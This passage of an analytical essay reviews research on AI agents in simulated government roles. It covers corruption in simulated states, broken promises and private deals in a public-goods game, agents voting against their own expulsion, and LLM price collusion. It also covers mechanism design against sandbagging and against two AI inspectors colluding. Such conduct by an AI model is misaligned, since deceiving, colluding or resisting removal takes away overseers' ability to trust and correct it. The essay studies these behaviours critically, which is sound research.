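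Anthropic's published prompts apply to its own website and apps, not to services that other organisations build on its models. A ministry that built such a service would normally write its own prompt, so citizens would need to see the ministry's prompt as well.

You can't tell what a model learned in training from its prompts or logs. Anyone can download the code and ratings behind Community Notes and check the result, but outsiders can't retrain Grok. They can test its behaviour, for example by asking the same question about Musk and about other business leaders. Because answers vary from one attempt to the next, rare biases take many tests to find. If a bias affects one answer in a hundred, an auditor who asks 100 questions has a 37 per cent chance of not seeing it, and one who asks 300 still has a 5 per cent chance. The auditor also has to recognise the bias and test the version the public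 uses.

Internal rules work only if the company is willing to enforce them. xAI already had a review process before the May incident. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) describes a similar lapse at the company's AI-written encyclopedia, which stopped reviewing edits without public notice.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI must give the EU's AI Office their model's system prompt and report which principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse. Signing is voluntary, and the report does not go to the public. The office could compare the report with the model's behaviour, but the code leaves the choice of principles largely to the developer.

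An owner can therefore favour one side openly. In early 2026 Musk promoted Grok 4.20 by praising its one-word answers to political questions, including "No" when asked whether Trump was racist, according to Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. xAI called it the only "non-woke" AI. OpenAI told the same outlet that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses showed detectable political bias, a figure from its own tests. Unlike a chatbot's customers, citizens usually can't switch to another model if they dislike the politics of the one their government uses.

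## Language models placed in government roles

When Grok searched for Musk's opinions before answering, it favoured its owner. A language model in public office might also favour itself, like an official who takes bribes or tries to stay in office. Diella has not yet judged a tender, so the evidence comes from simulations. In three studies from 2026, language models ran simulated institutions and sometimes acted in ways that would look self-interested in a person. This behaviour could come from something like an interest of the model's own, from imitating officials described in its training data, or from its instructions.

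### Corruption in three imaginary governments

*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026) tested six models, each playing every institution of a government. Each institution, such as the treasury, parliament or central bank, had its own goals and powers. The institutions took turns describing their actions, and a separate program worked out the consequences and kept a shared record.

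Vedanta and Kumaraguru used three government templates. The "communist" template has 21 institutions under a powerful executive, including a Politburo. The "socialist" template has 23, with an elected parliament and a formal role for unions and cooperatives. The "federal" template has 28 and copies the United States. Vedanta and Kumaraguru warn against treating the results as judgments of real governments.

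Another AI model then judged 28,112 transcript segments. A run counted as a governance failure if the judge found fairly serious corruption in at least one segment and was at least 70 per cent confident. The table shows the share of runs that failed, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. Each cell covers 10 runs, except those for GPT-5 mini, which cover 8, 10 and 12.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
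|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% (12–74) | 10% (0–45) | 80% (44–98) |
| GPT-5 mini | 88% (47–100) | 30% (7–65) | 75% (43–95) |
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 100% (69–100) | 70% (35–93) | 90% (56–100) |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 100% (69–100) | 100% (69–100) | 90% (56–100) |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 100% (69–100) | 100% (69–100) | 100% (69–100) |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 100% (69–100) | 100% (69–100) | 100% (69–100) |

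Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of the government matters more than the choice of model, at least among models that don't fail every time. Their table supports this only for Claude and GPT-5 mini. The combined average for these two models ranges from 20 to 78 per cent across the templates, while their individual averages are 43 and 64 per cent. With the two smaller Qwen models included, the template averages range from 53 to 84 per cent and the model averages from 43 to 97 per cent. Within the socialist template alone, models range from 10 to 100 per cent.

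Structure seems to matter for Claude, which failed in one run in ten under the socialist template and eight in ten under the federal one. If its true failure rate were the same under both, a gap this wide would arise less than once in a hundred times. It is hard to say which part of the structure is responsible. The paper attributes the difference to the socialist template's distributed authority and collective oversight, but the federal template also divides power, between a congress, courts and an audit office, and Claude failed twice as often there as under the Politburo.

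They also suggest that a capable enough model can overwhelm any structure. However, the model that failed every run on all three of the study's measures has only 4 billion parameters, and Claude, which is far more capable, failed least.

To check the judge, at least three people labelled each of 200 randomly chosen segments. The human majority agreed with 82 per cent of the judge's corruption flags, and the judge flagged 74 per cent of the segments that people considered corrupt. The paper therefore describes its rates as mildly conservative. That may be true of the rate per segment, but a single false alarm fails a whole run. If all the segments came from the 180 runs in the table, there were about 156 per run. A judge that wrongly flagged one clean segment in a hundred would then fail 79 per cent of honest runs. The real error rate must have been much lower for Claude, which passed nine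 of its ten socialist runs, but longer transcripts are still more likely to contain a false alarm.

It is also unclear whether the models were corrupt in their own roles or invented corrupt characters. One of the study's examples of bribery describes black-market syndicates paying off transport officers, who are characters the model invented.

According to the paper's abstract, light safeguards reduce the risk in some settings. One such safeguard was a short charter that banned bribes and collusion, but the test of its effect is listed in the paper as not run.

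### Promises, salaries and elections

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a game much like the one in which Koster and colleagues' system learned to win votes. Five agents each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 per cent and is divided equally. If everyone contributes everything, each agent ends the round with 32 tokens, but an agent that contributes nothing while the others give everything ends with 45.6. In some versions, a manager sees who gave what and can spend up to 10 tokens on punishment, each of which removes 3 tokens from the target. The heaviest punishment would leave that free-rider with 15.6.

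Grok 3 contributed in 16 per cent of its turns with no manager and no messages, and in all of them with a manager. The authors attribute the change to the threat of punishment, but agents with a manager could also send each other messages. In another of their experiments, messages alone raised Grok's rate to 95 per cent. Qwen Plus's rate rose from zero to 62 per cent with messages alone, and was between 56 and 76 per cent with a manager as well. Punishment therefore seems to have added little to the effect of messages.

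Qwen also broke 13.3 per cent of its promises across all the experiments, far more than any other model. When the manager punished anonymously, the share of promises that were deceptive rose from zero to 2.4 per cent for GPT-4o and to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. I would not read much into changes this small, because each setup had at most five trials and the paper gives no estimates of variance. Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed in 96 per cent of turns in one experiment and 55.5 per cent in another with the same rules.

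More models offered private deals when the manager received a salary of 5 tokens a round. Without a salary, only Claude and Qwen offered deals. With a salary, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok did too, and only GPT-4o offered none. But one example of a deal is a promise to contribute 10 tokens if the other agent does the same, which is ordinary cooperation. In another, Claude asks for a vote and promises to reward agents that cooperate, as an honest candidate might.

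Groups of five agents elected a manager every five rounds. When all five were copies of the same model, the first one elected won every later election, 27 in all. In mixed groups, the manager changed in 4 of 48 elections, each time between Claude and Grok. Voters who opposed the incumbent split their votes among several challengers, so an incumbent could win with two votes out of five, including its own. Copies of one model have little reason to expect a challenger to manage better, so the repeated wins may not reflect entrenched power.

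### Voting on who has to leave

In Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 fish a round to survive. They can propose laws written as short programs, which a checker tests before the agents vote. A law that passes runs automatically in every later round and can limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member.

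When the lake could feed everyone, nobody starved in 30 of 40 runs with laws and 21 of 40 without them. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time, but Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21 per cent. When the lake shrank until it could barely feed five, nobody starved in 2 of 40 runs with laws and 2 of 40 without them.

In the harshest version, the lake eventually yielded 28 fish a round, enough for four agents but not five. Only one of the 40 communities with laws avoided starvation. The agents often proposed expelling members, but across the three versions they passed only 1.6 per cent of the expulsion laws whose preview named someone.

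The agents were also less likely to vote to expel themselves than to expel others. In the runs without extended reasoning, an agent voted for an expulsion law it had written 66 per cent of the time if the preview named only others, and 19 per cent if the preview named that agent.

Rehm then kept one expulsion law the same and changed only the text around it. When scarcity was fatal, agents with no extra text accepted their own removal 34 per cent of the time. A note about their duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and a note telling them to follow their own interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent.

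How the law was presented also had a large effect. A law that would expel a named agent at once won 8 per cent of votes, while a version that would expel someone later, without naming anyone in the preview, won 55 per cent. In at least two thirds of the votes on the delayed version, the agent's written reason mentioned the removal, so most voters understood what they were approving. An operator who controlled the preview could therefore change the result without altering any votes or hiding the law.

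When the community started with 100 units in its treasury, it avoided starvation in 11 of 40 runs, ten of them without expelling any of its five agents. Letting the models reason at length before acting also produced 11 runs without starvation, but the community expelled members in every one.

### Programs that keep prices high

Concern about self-serving software is older than language models. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

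Suppose two firms sell road salt that costs them 10 dollars a tonne, and a city buys 100 tonnes a week from the cheaper one, or half from each if their prices are equal. At 15 dollars, each firm earns 250 a week, or 1,000 over four weeks. A firm that drops to 14 earns 400 in the first week. If its rival then forces both prices down to 11 for three weeks, it earns 50 in each, for a total of 550, so a program that has tried both holding the price and cutting it will keep the price at 15.

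In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that pricing agents built on language models also settled on high prices without being told to collude, and that apparently harmless changes in the wording of the prompt affected how high those prices were. This matters for public procurement because bidders, like the ministry, can use automated agents. Investigators of bidding cartels usually look for an agreement, but these programs keep prices high without making one.

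The programs' objective was their owners' profit, so their behaviour can be explained without assuming they had interests of their own. The same objective could lead them to compete or collude, depending on what they learned about each other.

### Interest, imitation or instruction

The prompt explains much of the agents' behaviour in Seyedin and colleagues' game, because it told each agent to maximise its own total earnings. An agent that contributes a token gets only 0.32 back, so Qwen's refusal to contribute was the correct response in a single round without a manager. Claude and GPT-4o, which gave about half their tokens, followed the instruction less closely. The prompt did not tell Qwen to break promises, but doing so served the goal Qwen had been given.

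Imitation plausibly explains much of the corruption in Vedanta and Kumaraguru's governments. Models learn from histories, novels and news reports in which Politburos and ministries are often corrupt, and a realistic continuation of such a story may include a bribe. Vedanta and Kumaraguru removed the three regime labels from GPT-5 mini's prompts and saw broadly the same pattern. However, a model can recognise a government from the names of its offices, which weakens this result as evidence against imitation.

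Rehm's results are the best evidence against a fixed interest in survival, because a short note was enough to make agents accept or refuse removal. They don't rule out a weaker default interest, because most models still protected themselves more than others without a note. But a model that was only playing a character called Alex would probably also have Alex vote against exile.

Several experiments could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could repeat Seyedin and colleagues' game without the earnings goal, or with an instruction to maximise the group's earnings. If the deals and broken promises disappeared, the prompt would be responsible. To test for imitation, they could keep each office's powers but give it a neutral name or one that people associate with honesty. If the model has an interest of its own, that interest should persist through both changes and lead to similar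 choices in unrelated tasks, even when the model has to give up part of its assigned goal to pursue it.

What a government should do about selfish behaviour in a model depends on the cause. If the prompt causes it, control over the prompt matters most, because a dishonest operator could make an agent selfish with one sentence. If the model is imitating, neutral names and different training might reduce the behaviour. An interest that persisted whatever the instructions would be harder to deal with, because the model might behave well during a test to gain more power afterwards.

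All three studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most of their other models were older, smaller or both. Seyedin and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Grok 3, and Rehm used the Mini and Nano versions of GPT-5.4. None tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. Stronger models might follow rules better, but they might also be better at recognising when they are being tested.

### Agents that can hide what they can do

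Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, ask how to govern an AI agent without knowing what it wants or what it can do. They interpret an AI's preferences either as the rewards it pursues or as shorthand for consistent behaviour, in the way that economists infer a shopper's tastes from her purchases. The second interpretation doesn't require the AI to have inner desires, but its choices must be reasonably stable. They add that preferences usually depend on the agent's instructions, which fits Rehm's results.

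In one model, an agent's type consists of its preferences, the actions it can take and the information it can obtain. The agent first reports a type, for example through its score on a test. The designer then recommends an action and sets rewards or prohibitions, and the agent acts. An agent cannot pass a test that is beyond its ability, but it can deliberately fail one it could pass, which AI researchers call sandbagging.

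This changes the revelation principle, because the standard proof takes for granted that a participant of one type can play any other type's strategy. A weak agent cannot play a strong agent's strategy, so the designer only has to deter the lies that an agent is able to tell. But the agent also acts after reporting, and could pose as harmless and then do something dangerous. If t is its true type, the mechanism therefore has to satisfy

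u(a(t), t) + r(t, a(t)) ≥ u(d, t) + r(s, d)

for every type s that it can imitate and every action d that it can take. Here a(t) is the recommended action, u is the agent's own benefit and r is the reward. (This version leaves out uncertainty about the world.) Bergemann and colleagues proved that whatever any mechanism in their model can achieve, one with honest reports and obedient actions can achieve too. The proof assumes that if a first type can imitate a second, and the second a third, then the first can imitate the third.

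Suppose a ministry lets an AI agent decide how much to spend on a repair. The right amount is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 million euros. The agent has accurate information about the right amount, but its objective is to spend a fixed sum more, called its bias. The ministry can only set a spending cap. A weak version of the agent can handle contracts up to 700,000 euros and has a bias of 100,000 euros. A strong version can handle any contract and has a bias of 400,000 euros.

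If the ministry knew it had the strong version, the best cap would be 600,000. The agent would then spend exactly 600,000 whenever the right amount was above 200,000, and 600,000 is the average of the right amounts in those cases. The weak version needs no cap below its limit of 700,000. But if the ministry offers a cap of 700,000 for a low test score and 600,000 for a high one, the strong version will deliberately score low to get the higher cap. If the two versions are equally likely, the ministry does best to ignore the test and cap both at 700,000.

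The test becomes useful if stronger agents are less biased. The ministry can then raise the cap with the score, and no agent gains by hiding its ability. Bergemann and colleagues show that the designer in this case does as well as if she knew the agent's type. Policies that give AI systems more freedom when they show more ability therefore make sense only if more capable systems also have better intentions. Policies that restrict high scorers give models a reason to score low.

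The theory can apply even if the agent doesn't understand it, because if developers retrain models whose misconduct they detect, the models that remain may be those that misbehave only when nobody can see.

### Two agents that inspect the same contractor

Bergemann and colleagues also show how agents could check each other when nobody else knows the truth. In their simplest example, which I have turned into an inspection, a contractor is equally likely to be sound or unsound. If it is sound, both agents see a good sign. If not, one of them, chosen at random, sees a bad sign. The government wants to approve the contractor only if both signs are good, but each agent prefers approval. One part of the reward cancels that preference, and another part scores each agent's report against the other's:

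| Agent's report | Score if the other reports "good" | Score if the other reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Bad | 1 | −1 |

An agent that sees a bad sign knows the other saw a good one, so it scores 1 by telling the truth and 7/9 by lying. An agent that sees a good sign thinks there is a two-thirds chance the other did too, so it expects to score 5/9 by telling the truth and 1/3 by lying. Honesty is therefore best for each agent if the other is honest. In general, if different types of agent hold different beliefs about the others, and the designer knows those beliefs and can make rewards as large as necessary, she can get agents to follow any rule they can carry out.

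But the agents can do better by colluding. Each scores an average of 2/3 if both are honest, but 7/9 if they agree always to report "good", in which case the government approves every contractor. An agent that sees a bad sign would gain by breaking the agreement, so the collusion works only if both agents keep their word. Bergemann and colleagues prove that honesty is one equilibrium and leave preventing collusion to later work. In Seyedin and colleagues' game, the agents kept only 18 per cent of the private deals that the researchers could trace from vote to reward, but those agents had been told to maximise their own earnings. Two copies of a model told to cooperate might keep their deals more reliably.
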